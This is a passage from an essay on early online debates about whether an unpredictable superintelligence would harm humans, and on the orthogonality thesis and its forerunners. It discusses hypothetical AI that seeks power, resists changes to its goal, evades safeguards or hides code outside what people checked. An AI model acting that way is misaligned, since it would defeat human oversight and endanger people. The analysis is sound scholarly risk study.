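3. So a superintelligence will probably harm humans.

Being unable to predict a superintelligence does not support the claim that it would harm us. Someone could argue just as well from the same ignorance that it would help us. In March 2000 Xiaoguang Li summarised den Otter's view by comparing a Power to a detonating fusion bomb. Another list member objected that a bomb is certain to be destructive, whereas with a being nobody can predict, "we don't know if it will be destructive or not".

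Being unable to predict a superintelligence is a good reason not to assume that it will be kind. But expecting harm, or assigning it a probability, requires a further premise, and den Otter tried several.

### Fifty per cent, or some other number

Den Otter wrote that without hard data either way, "we must assume a 50% chance of AIs causing our extinction". Yudkowsky replied on 9 January 2000, "That's good enough for me!" Later that day, den Otter explained that he thought the chance was much higher, and had used 50 per cent because it was less controversial.

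Philosophers call the rule he used the principle of indifference. If you have no reason to favour one possibility over another, you give them equal probabilities. This works well for dice, because a die has six similar faces and everyone agrees on how to count them. Nobody knows how to count the things a superintelligence might do, so the probabilities depend on how you list them. Each row below treats its listed outcomes as equally likely.

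| Possible outcomes | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| It kills us; it does not | 50% |
| It is evil; indifferent; benevolent (and only an evil one kills us) | 33% |
| It is evil; indifferent; benevolent (and an indifferent one kills us too) | 67% |
| It kills us; enslaves us; ignores us; makes us its equals | 25% |
| It kills us for our atoms; for its own safety; by accident; it lets us live | 75% |

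Someone who knew nothing about superintelligence would have no reason to prefer one row to another, so ignorance cannot justify the answer of 50 per cent. Den Otter himself used more than one list. In a message of August 1998 he thought it reasonable to assume that superintelligences were equally likely to be indifferent, evil or benevolent, and he gave "roughly 33 %" to the possibility that some would help humans upgrade. In January 2000 he started from an even split between extinction and survival, then pointed out that survival might be miserable, which left 25 per cent for paradise. He had lowered the probability of a good outcome without mentioning any new evidence about it.

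Den Otter objected to a probability that Yudkowsky had made up, though his own figure of 50 per cent had no better source. Yudkowsky had put den Otter's chance of surviving at 30 per cent if a machine became the first Power, and at 0.1 per cent if den Otter joined a thousand people who had their minds copied into computers, since only one of them could win. When den Otter asked where the 30 per cent came from, Yudkowsky said he had pulled it "out of thin air". Den Otter rightly answered on 18 March 2000 that the figure could then be anything, even less than 0.1 per cent.

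Mitchell Porter had already made fun of this way of settling things. On 20 September 1998, at the end of the discussion that Hanson had organised about Vinge, he told the Extropians list that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. He reported that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to humans and would not uplift them, but that whether it would leave them alone "remains uncertain". He also rejected Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would spread through space at nearly the speed of light. Porter announced seven definite findings in all, and if each question were an even bet, independent of the others, his chance of being right about all seven would be 1 in 128.

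Den Otter, at least, didn't claim to know what motives a superintelligence would have. By March 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that the two of them agreed that AI motivations were "a coinflip". The assumptions he listed were that nobody can coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code, and that nobody knows whether such a mind acquires its own motives or keeps the ones it was given. They still disagreed about whether to build one, because Yudkowsky thought the alternative was worse and den Otter hoped to become a Power himself.

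Yudkowsky argued that equal odds also counted against den Otter's plan. If becoming a Power might destroy a person's concern for others, it might just as easily destroy his concern for himself, and he could replace himself with something he would not now recognise. Den Otter replied that survival ranks well above altruism, since a mind has to be alive to achieve anything. That may be true, but it assumes some knowledge of how Powers will behave.

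### How few worlds suit humans

A better premise is that humans can live in only a few of the worlds a superintelligence might produce. People need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures. Suppose, for simplicity, that we depend on ten independent conditions, each of which holds in half of all possible arrangements of the Earth. All ten then hold in only one arrangement in 1,024. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about methods, writing that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that the great majority of them are unsafe. For example, a machine could get rid of a disease by curing the patients or by killing them.

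Unlike an appeal to equal odds, this premise gives a reason to expect harm rather than help. But it concerns only how many possible worlds are bad, not how likely a machine is to choose one. Nearly every way of piling up ten thousand bricks fails to make a house, yet bricklayers routinely build houses because they are trying to.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) deals with the same gap in a case where the dangerous systems are the rare ones. It considers AI systems that predict whether actions are safe, and harms that would require many false but mutually consistent assurances of safety. The paper warns that even if systems that would give such assurances are rare among those that fit the training data equally well, training might still concentrate probability on them. It then argues that this probably won't happen, because of how the training is set up. Whether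 the rare systems are dangerous or safe, you have to know how systems are selected to judge how likely the rare ones are.

Whether we should fear a superintelligence we can't predict depends largely on its goals. If it wants humans to flourish, it will look for one of the rare worlds in which they do, and its intelligence will help it find one. The argument for fear works if the machine wants something else and changes the Earth a great deal to get it. A machine that changed very little would leave us in a world that already suits us.

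### Ants, dogs and oil companies

In August 1998 den Otter asked whether humans would uplift ants, mice, dogs or monkeys "to rule the world as our equals". He thought not, and he saw no reason why a superintelligence, which "needs NO-ONE", would do it for us. Max More answered that some superintelligences would want to help humans upgrade, to add minds with different points of view. He also pointed out that rich oil companies build hospitals in central Africa. Den Otter replied that companies need a good reputation because nobody in our society is fully independent, while a real superintelligence would be "fully autonomous".

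Vinge and Warwick had also reasoned from how humans treat animals. That record could justify pessimism if it were clear which cases to count, but humans farm pigs, spoil dogs, and ignore most beetles. Peter McCluskey considered different cases, writing that people have plenty of experience with small differences in speed of thought, and that thinking faster than others has never been enough for total conquest. Den Otter answered that what mattered was superior intelligence. McCluskey replied on 20 August that den Otter was assuming, without justification, that this advantage would arrive in one sudden leap. Freitas Groff (2023) tried to estimate the danger from AI systematically, by collecting past rates of extinction and similar disasters for several "reference classes", or groups of comparable events. He had to make several decisions about which data to use before he could interpret or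 combine the rates.

Den Otter's argument had a more serious problem. In his reply to More, he called a superintelligence "basically an alien life form" and said there was no guarantee that it would behave like people. If so, the way people treat ants is poor evidence of how it would treat us, and he could not rely fully on both the ant comparison and its alien nature.

Den Otter returned to the comparison with animals in March 2000. A snake has to eat and a rodent has to avoid being eaten, he wrote, so each is right from its own point of view, and a conflict between humans and machines would probably be no different. Yudkowsky objected that snakes and rodents had evolved and AIs had not. Den Otter replied that AIs would have to evolve to become superintelligent. If he was right, the argument from selection applies to them and implies that they will compete for resources, so they are not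 completely unpredictable.

### A loss nobody can undo

Extinction is permanent, so a person might think that even a small chance of it justifies fear, as long as the chance is large enough to take seriously. In September 1998, after Yudkowsky remarked that we might not die at all, den Otter asked, "But we can't rely on that, can we?"

Yudkowsky answered the next day that it depended on what "rely" meant. He said we could not assume a 90 per cent chance of survival, but we could act as if we had one, because there was no safe alternative. He thought the world was so unstable that it would end either in a singularity or in a war fought with nuclear weapons or nanotechnology. Den Otter replied that people should weigh the risk of such a disaster during the extra years of waiting against the risk that a machine would kill everyone, and ask "what's safer" rather than what was easier.

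That is a sensible way to compare the two plans. Let *q* be the chance that a superintelligence built now destroys humanity. Let *r* be the chance that something else does so while people wait, and *q′* the chance that a superintelligence built after the wait destroys it. The total risk of waiting is

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *q′*

Suppose *q* is 50 per cent and waiting would reduce it to 30 per cent. If waiting itself carries a 10 per cent risk, the total risk is 10 + 27 = 37 per cent, and people should wait. If it carries a 40 per cent risk, as someone with Yudkowsky's view of the world might think, the total is 40 + 18 = 58 per cent, and they should not.

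The two men disagreed mainly about *r*. In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, which did not happen. Den Otter thought Yudkowsky was overestimating "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people".

People can lower *q′* only by learning something about how a superintelligence will behave. If superintelligence is completely unpredictable, they can't learn anything, so *q′* stays at 50 per cent. A wait with a 10 per cent risk then brings the total risk to 55 per cent, which is worse than building the machine now. Bostrom said in 1998 that unpredictability would make steering pointless, and it makes this kind of delay pointless too. Unpredictability might still justify never building a superintelligence, and den Otter said he would prefer no singularity to one that left him at the mercy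 of "posthuman Gods".

Yudkowsky proposed a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would protect everyone and share out resources, and wrote that if it didn't turn on people in the first few hours, "you're safe forever". Den Otter doubted this, saying it was "pretty much a mathematical certainty" that more time brings more opportunities for something to go wrong. But more opportunities need not add up to a large risk. If the chance of disaster were 1 per cent every year, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If it were 1 per cent in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk would never reach 2 per cent.

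*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the premises behind opposing views of AI risk, sets out Yampolskiy's case in similar terms. People can recover from a mistake in cybersecurity, but not from an existential disaster. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. To guarantee it, he argues, people would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keep it that way for a hundred years or more. This standard seems too strict, because most bugs don't kill anyone. Yudkowsky had already said in 2000 that getting the Sysop right the first time meant "not flawlessness but flaw tolerance", though he didn't show that anyone could achieve even that.

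### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

All the premises so far try to get from ignorance to a forecast. But people can be ignorant of one thing and well informed about another. Suppose you are a weak chess player facing a world champion. At each turn you narrow the champion's next move down to three candidates, each equally likely. The chance that you correctly predict 40 moves in a row is

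(1/3)⁴⁰ ≈ 1 in 12 billion billion

You might be unable to predict a better player's moves and still reasonably be 99.9 per cent sure that you will lose. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that against an even better player you would find the moves harder to guess and be surer of the result, a combination known as Vingean uncertainty.

In a blog post of 25 October 2008, "Belief in Intelligence", Yudkowsky says that he can predict the outcome of a process without predicting any of its intermediate steps. *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post, quotes the passage. A reader objected that the same is true of coins, which aren't intelligent. Nobody can predict a single toss, but about half of a large number of tosses will be heads.

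With coins, you work out the total from the odds of each toss. The same method would give the wrong answer in chess, because RandomBlue, the imaginary player that picks moves using the odds you give the champion's moves, is much easier to beat than the champion. You expect to lose to the champion because you know the champion is good at winning and wants to win, which those odds don't include.

Now suppose that the champion may have bet money on you and be trying to lose. Let *g* be the chance that the champion wants to win, and suppose that a champion gets the desired result 99.9 per cent of the time. Ignoring draws, your chance of losing is

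*g* × 99.9% + (1 − *g*) × 0.1%

If *g* is 1, you will almost certainly lose, and if it is 0, you will almost certainly win. If you have no idea and put *g* at one half, your chance of losing is 50 per cent, which is also den Otter's number. The champion's skill makes the result more certain once you know the goal, but you can't use it to predict the result if you don't.

The fear of an unknowable mind therefore supports a definite forecast of disaster only if we also assume that the mind's goals differ from ours, and even that may not be enough. In chess, if one player wins, the other loses, but a superintelligence could want something that does us no harm. To expect defeat, we also need a reason to think that its goals will conflict with ours.

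### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

In 2012 Bostrom described three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do, even if humans couldn't understand its thinking. The first, which he had already suggested in 1998, is to ask what its designers want, if they are competent enough to give it a goal that it keeps. The second is to ask whose motives it inherited, since a machine copied from a human brain might keep that person's motives. Den Otter preferred uploading to AI for this reason, saying "you know more or less what you can expect". He had been less confident in 1998, when he told More that becoming a superintelligence would probably change his motives.

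Neither route tells us in general whether to be afraid. A competent designer may have good or bad intentions, and so may the person whose brain somebody copies. The third route comes closer because it requires almost no knowledge of the machine's final goals. Machines with very different final goals have the same instrumental reasons to survive and gather resources. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise these reasons, so this kind of prediction becomes more reliable as machines become more intelligent.

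Den Otter had made a rougher version of this argument by March 2000. He argued that a mind with any goal must stay alive to achieve it, that survival requires control over one's surroundings, and that other intelligent beings reduce that control. A fully rational superintelligence would therefore rank everyone else by threat and benefit. This argument justifies his fear much better than his remarks about unpredictability do, and it contradicts them, since it is a prediction of how a superintelligence would behave.

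But he assumed too quickly that a machine with a reason to survive also has a reason to kill. Yudkowsky pointed out that destroying humans because they threaten "the goal of manufacturing shoes" might be valid reasoning, while destroying humans because they threaten the goal of protecting humans makes no sense. A machine with either goal has a reason to survive and might want electricity and computers, but only the one making shoes has a reason to sacrifice us for them. Instrumental goals can explain why so many different final goals would be dangerous, but they don't show that all of them would be. A pessimist still has to argue that the machine will probably get a dangerous one.

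Den Otter tried to argue this. He called the wish to help humans an arbitrary preference, like a favourite colour, and said he would be very surprised if superintelligences generally had it. Yudkowsky replied that survival was no less arbitrary as an ultimate goal. Both claims may be true, since a machine can want to survive as a means to some other goal. Den Otter's expectation is reasonable if nobody deliberately gives the machine a concern for humans, but people might do so.

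### When unpredictability is itself the danger

Yampolskiy thinks unpredictability is dangerous whether or not we know the machine's goals. His 2019 paper concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", but that people can still make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design. He repeats the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), as part of a larger argument about whether people can control AI at all.

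Yampolskiy is concerned about safeguards. People who guard against a machine have to imagine what it might try, but it may use facts they do not know, and blocking the methods they foresee is of little use if it finds another. He quotes an argument from Arbital that the 10th century could not have contained the 20th, even though everyone involved was human. He also quotes a legal scholar who doubts that the law can encourage or deter effects that nobody can foresee.

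Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It implies that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will ever produce a particular output. But engineers do not have to check every possible program. They can try to write one whose behaviour they can prove. *Why They Disagree* records Yampolskiy's answer that such proofs never give complete certainty, and that a machine able to modify itself could store parts of its code outside the system that people had checked.

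How much danger unpredictability adds depends on the machine's goals. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that its goals are harmful, and that safeguards would stop it nine times out of ten if people could foresee its methods. The risk of harm is then 1 per cent. If its methods are so surprising that the safeguards never work, the risk rises to 10 per cent. If there is no chance that its goals are harmful, the failure of safeguards against hostility adds no risk.

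Recent writers often say that unpredictability multiplies other risks in this way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) holds that it amplifies every other kind of AI risk, though the paper mostly means that people fail to predict progress. In 2021, for example, forecasters expected the best AI model to score 12.7 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it scored 50.3 per cent. Forecasters who keep guessing too low can learn to guess higher, so this isn't pure ignorance. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, goes further and says that much of the risk lies in our inability to predict exactly what it is. That inability is a good reason to prepare for several kinds of disaster, but it doesn't make any of them more likely.

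Unpredictability can also be dangerous when the machine has no wish to harm anyone. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that even if a superintelligence wanted to follow our instructions, it would be difficult to give it sensible ones. If ants could give orders to a city council that sincerely wanted to obey, they might ask for more sugar and fewer spiders. They could not ask the council to move a planned road away from the nest, because they don't know what a road is and could not tell from the surveyors' pegs that anything was wrong. The council might know enough about ants to protect them without being asked, but the ants would have no way to check.

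## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and what would count as anticipating it?

Conitzer's imaginary city council wants to obey the ants, and fails only because the ants don't know what to ask for. But an equally competent council could care only about parking spaces. The orthogonality thesis extends this possibility to every kind of mind and nearly every kind of goal.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. The axes are orthogonal, or at right angles, so moving along one does not change your position on the other. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

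By "intelligence" Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is narrower than his 1998 definition of superintelligence, which included general wisdom and social skills. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that someone can be intelligent in this sense without being reasonable. A man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but the man may still be an excellent planner who schedules every dentist visit for a Tuesday.

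The words "more or less" cover some real exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". His counterexamples include an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient, and a goal so complicated that the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. He sets such cases aside and defends the thesis only for highly intelligent agents, since anyone can make a clever agent stupider. In his version, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of manageable complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

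Yudkowsky describes a stronger version in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online entry that he edits with others. It claims that a strange goal makes it no harder for an intelligent agent to exist, beyond the difficulty of computing how to pursue that goal. If an alien credibly offered humans a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip they made, they would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. But these people want the money, so the example shows that planning for paperclips is no harder than other planning, and leaves open whether a mind could want paperclips for their own sake.

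### What the thesis does not imply

The thesis is about which goals are possible, and it does not imply that a machine's goals will be random. Armstrong expects the first AIs to be built by a particular team with its own methods and aims, so their goals will probably fall within a small part of the space of possible goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to such a team that high intelligence will not produce good goals by itself.

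The orthogonality thesis doesn't make bad goals likely either. If nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal, a brilliant machine could also be kind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a "switcheroo" that replaces the modest claim about possibility with a stronger one and so exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom also believes that machines with simple, arbitrary goals would be easier to build, but that is a separate claim about engineering and needs its own support.

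Bostrom's argument that odd goals could be dangerous also depends on the other half of his paper, on instrumental goals. A machine whose final goal is to calculate decimals of pi may cooperate with humans for as long as cooperation produces more decimals. If it ever predicts that destroying humans would produce more, its behaviour will change at once. Even with both halves, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes only that if most possible final goals would lead an agent to seek power, people about to release a very capable agent should not be extremely confident that it won't.

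### The arguments for it

Bostrom's main argument is that finding the best means to an end is the same kind of activity whatever the end is. A mind that is good at it could therefore pursue any goal.

Bostrom finds further support in David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth, including every truth about ethics, and still want what it wanted before. Bostrom also explains how the thesis could survive if Hume was wrong. The machine might have a desire strong enough to outweigh anything its beliefs moved it to do, or it might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Its design might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, although it still steers the world towards some goal.

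Armstrong argues from what could exist or what people could build, and leaves moral philosophy aside because nobody can currently settle its disputes by experiment. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that is about as good as any agent can be at collecting whatever reward you specify. No computer could run AIXI, but he imagines a similar agent, with impossible resources and the goal of making paperclips, that tries to design a paperclip-maker for the real world. If it could succeed, then such a machine is possible, whoever builds it. Someone who denies this has to say that the super-agent would fail, and that a human society would also fail even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive.

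This shows how much a critic has to deny, but it does not prove the thesis. A believer in moral convergence could reply that their view predicts failure, because even a million years is not enough to do something impossible, such as squaring the circle.

For machines of about human ability, Armstrong points to the range of human goals, which already runs from those of religious saints to those of serial killers and "self-cannibals". Designers could extend this range. People with a gun to their heads will work hard at tasks they care nothing about, and a designer could build a similar threat into a program. A simple part would measure progress towards the goal and threaten a clever part that wants to survive, so the whole program would use the clever part's intelligence to pursue the goal.

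A very clever hostage would presumably find a way to disarm the gunman. Armstrong has another argument for superhuman machines:

1. Suppose people can build an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the likely results of different actions.
2. They connect it to a machine of human ability that wants, say, paperclips.
3. The second machine asks the Oracle what each of its options would lead to, and takes the one that yields the most paperclips.
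4. Together the two machines behave like a superintelligence that wants paperclips.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to hold that nobody could build an Oracle, which is odd because every superintelligence must be able to make such predictions for its own use. But the argument depends on the Oracle's answers being accurate, and if high intelligence brought a conscience with it, the Oracle might refuse to answer or lie. Armstrong replies to such ideas that builders who foresaw the problem would do all they could to prevent it, and a believer in convergence has to say that they would always fail. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He claims to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, but not to have proved it.

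Existing systems also provide some evidence. Dung observes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, can make systems excellent at pursuing more or less any reward engineers specify. He leaves open whether this would hold for a superintelligence, since perhaps only certain rewards could produce such broad abilities.

### Would knowing what is right be enough?

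Yudkowsky believed in 1998 that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and be moved by it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this hope the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because it requires several disputed views to all be true: objective moral truths exist, every sufficiently intelligent mind can learn them, and every such mind that knows them will act on them.

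The last requirement is a strong form of what *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) calls motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement always brings at least some motivation. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41 per cent did so for internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks believers in objective moral truths are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably smaller.

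Dung grants a strict version of internalism for the sake of argument, and says that it still would not protect us. Some people, perhaps including psychopaths, can discuss ethics expertly and feel no pull to behave well. Internalists conclude that these people are using moral words without making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, so such a machine would not refute internalism.

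*Against Coercion* (2026) presents the hope more confidently. It predicts that if moral truths are objective and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt those truths whatever its designers want. But it also says that moral agents deserve praise and blame only because they can break moral rules. If so, a genuine moral agent could know the rules and still break them, and the prediction does not follow.

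Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true but thinks people should give it some probability, which lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it. He also describes possibilities between the Tall Order and the orthogonality thesis. A machine's goal may change as the machine reflects. According to the orthogonality thesis, the machine could end up with almost any goal, and according to the Tall Order, it always ends up with the same one. If there were instead a limited number of goals it could end up with, builders could not freely choose the machine's goal, but they could try to start it with a goal close to a good one.

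### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis as a claim about planning skill, but deny that it gives anyone a reason to fear superintelligence. They reconstruct the usual argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
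3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" changes its meaning during the argument. A superintelligence is supposed to have more of what humans have, and humans can step back from a goal and ask whether it is worth pursuing. Bostrom's thesis concerns only the ability to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A program that plays superhuman Go is no danger while it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise something like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". They ask why a program that can realise this would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

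Häggström replies that greater intelligence also makes a mind better at avoiding false beliefs, so a superintelligence would be less likely than we are to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. For a program whose only goal is to win at Go, "worse" means "fewer wins". If killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, the program will correctly conclude that the killing makes nothing worse. It could also understand that the killing breaks the Ten Commandments and not care.

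A paperclip-maker that reconsidered its goal would judge each alternative by how many paperclips it would lead to, so, like the bench-maker, it would nearly always keep the goal it has. Häggström describes an exception. A stronger machine threatens to destroy the paperclip-maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip-maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it offers a permanent, mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip-maker agrees because changing its goal will result in more paperclips.

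Häggström admits that his reasoning is a little circular. It assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of this kind, which would be false if moral truth motivated every intelligent mind. But the comparison with the army does not help Müller and Cannon much either. The general gives up the battle to win the war, so she too judges one goal by another that she already has. Taking a wider view does not tell her whether the war is worth winning. The danger also does not require a machine that surpasses us at everything. Good's intelligence explosion needs a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and a takeover needs one that can out-plan them, but neither machine has to be wiser about ethics.

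### Do rational agents keep their goals, or have any?

Häggström and Dung both assume that a rational agent will normally protect its final goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) denies this. It argues that being rational about means requires an agent to take suitable steps towards the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any of its goals. For example, a machine that stops wanting paperclips at noon has no reason to make them afterwards.

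This could be answered by pointing out that a machine that sees the change coming at eleven o'clock still wants paperclips at that point, and so has a reason to prevent it. But even if the paper is right, it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because having no reason to keep a goal doesn't lead a machine to adopt a better one. It would, however, make us less confident that a machine that starts out kind will stay kind.

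*After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay, argues that rational people don't have final goals, but instead fit their actions to practices, which are networks of activities with their own standards for doing them well. It argues that rational AIs shouldn't have goals either. If this is right, the goal axis of Bostrom's graph does not apply to us. But advice against building AIs with goals would have little point if nobody could build them. Chalmers similarly thinks it is not obvious that human minds keep their goals separate from their reasoning, or that every AI will, but he is certain that such designs are possible, at least in limited systems.

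Other recent objections concern what is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that language models already understand a good deal of morality, which makes them less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to other features may depend on each other. If so, nobody could easily remove a machine's moral sense without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Even if all these writers are right about the machines that people will probably build, a brilliant paperclip-maker could still be possible. Because the thesis claims so little, it is hard to refute but cannot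 justify much fear on its own.

### How the thesis differs from the two fears

Someone who thinks superintelligence is unknowable and someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis will both refuse to infer that an intelligent machine is kind. But if nobody can know anything about the machine's goals, there is nothing further to investigate. If the thesis is right, something other than intelligence determines a mind's goals, such as its design, its training, the brain it started as a copy of, or the competition it survived. People can study these things and may be able to choose some of them. Bostrom says that the thesis does not make superintelligences unpredictable, and then gives three ways to predict them.

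Value divergence is a forecast. If the first superintelligence wanted exactly what humans want, the forecast would be wrong, but the thesis would be unaffected. A hostile superintelligence would not prove the thesis either, since it might be hostile for a reason that applies to every intelligent mind.

| | Kind of claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unknowability** | About the limits of human knowledge | People reliably predicting or understanding a superintelligence |
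| **Value divergence** | A forecast about the machines people will build | Superintelligences whose goals match ours |
| **Orthogonality thesis** | About which minds could exist | A proof that high intelligence rules out a wide range of goals |

### From benches to paperclips

Bostrom published the thesis fourteen years after he wrote about the bench-maker. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about benevolence by 2001, when he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom replaced the benches with paperclips and imagined a machine that "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". He still held that a friendly machine would not want to stop being friendly, but he limited the claim to minds with a clearly identified top goal, and recommended building superintelligences that way. In 2010 Fox and Shulman published "Superintelligence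 does not imply benevolence", which Müller and Cannon discuss. The same year Chalmers contrasted Hume's view that a perfectly rational mind could have any values with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, Chalmers wrote, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion". He leaned towards Hume but was not certain.

Häggström finds the thesis implicit in a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. Bostrom's paper quotes its passage about old science-fiction magazine covers, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently thought the woman was attractive in herself and never asked whether a giant insect would find her so. Someone who expects a superintelligence to notice that paperclips are pointless may be making a similar mistake, by treating pointlessness as a property of the paperclips.

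### Four criteria for a forerunner

A forerunner is a writer who stated a later thesis, or a necessary part of it, and not merely a conclusion that the thesis also supports. "We cannot assume that the machine will be kind" is only a conclusion of this sort. People can reach it from the orthogonality thesis, but also from ignorance, from Darwinian competition or from the way humans treat pigs. A writer who anticipated the thesis itself would meet four criteria:

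1. **The writer separates intelligence from goals.** How good a mind is at getting what it wants must be one question, and what it wants another. Someone who thinks that cleverer machines will necessarily be hungrier for power ties the two together as firmly as someone who thinks they will necessarily be kinder.
2. **The writer claims a real possibility.** "For all we know, it may be hostile" describes our ignorance. "A machine could be brilliant and care only about sand" describes a mind that could exist.
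3. **The writer allows for non-human goals without malice.** A machine that hates its makers or longs to rule them has a human motive in a metal body. The thesis also covers goals that no human ever had, in machines that bear nobody a grudge.
4. **The writer denies that greater intelligence would correct such goals.** Otherwise one could admit that a machine might start with a silly goal and expect it to grow out of it, as children do.

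The last criterion is probably the hardest to meet, because a writer has to think of the possibility of correction before denying it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about this possibility in December 1998. A writer who never raised it does not meet the criterion. Someone who meets only some of the criteria may still have stated a necessary part of the thesis, and that part is worth identifying.

### Skinner's warning

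Anyone who reads old texts with a list like this is likely to find what they are looking for. The historian Quentin Skinner described this danger in "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969). Historians create what he called a "mythology of doctrines" when they expect past writers to have had a view on every subject that later became important, and build one for them out of scattered remarks. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer who made some remarks about the different roles of a ruler and a people. Scholars had debated whether Marsilius held the doctrine of the separation of powers, although the arguments that gave rise to it began long after his death. Skinner proposed that historians should not say a writer meant something that the writer could never have accepted as a correct description of what he meant.

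To count as anticipating the thesis, an early writer should have been able to answer "Yes, that was my point", and not "I hadn't thought of that", if someone had explained it to them. The writer need not have used the word "orthogonality", since that requirement would exclude everybody. The purpose of a remark also matters. A sentence about a machine's aims might belong to an argument about who should control the machine, and its author might have had no interest in what goals are possible for minds in general. A historian may point out implications that an author missed, but should not credit the author with having seen them.

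The same caution applies to later classifications of the early writers, because the people who made them had other purposes. Chalmers reports a scheme that Yudkowsky proposed in 2007, which has three schools: accelerating change, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil; the event horizon, associated with Vinge; and the intelligence explosion, associated with Good. The scheme sorts uses of the word "singularity" rather than views about goals, so a reader who knows that Vinge belongs to one school and Good to another still doesn't know whether either man thought a brilliant machine could want anything at all. Chalmers takes Good's explosion as the core meaning of the word. When he discusses the values of machines, he refers to Hume, Kant and *Creating Friendly AI*, and does not mention what Good or Vinge thought about the subject.

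Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, which he posted as lukeprog, sorts the early writers by their ideas. He files Good's 1959 remark under the need for human-friendly goals. He files Lukasiewicz's 1974 remark under our inability to predict what follows superintelligence, and refers readers there to Vinge's 1993 essay as well. Vinge's entry is about why confinement would fail. This sorting comes close to separating a fear about goals from a fear of the unknowable, but the timeline stops at 1993, and none of its headings is about intelligence and goals being independent. Muehlhauser cites Bostrom's 2012 paper only for its account of instrumental goals, an idea he found in a 1977 novel about a computer program that learns to protect itself.

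He also gave some old passages newer labels. In one heading, he credits Good in 1970 with the idea of "pointless" optimization by a superintelligence, which suggests a machine devoted to something like paperclips. But in that passage, the one about the "zombie world", Good found the lack of consciousness pointless and said nothing about the machines having a pointless goal.
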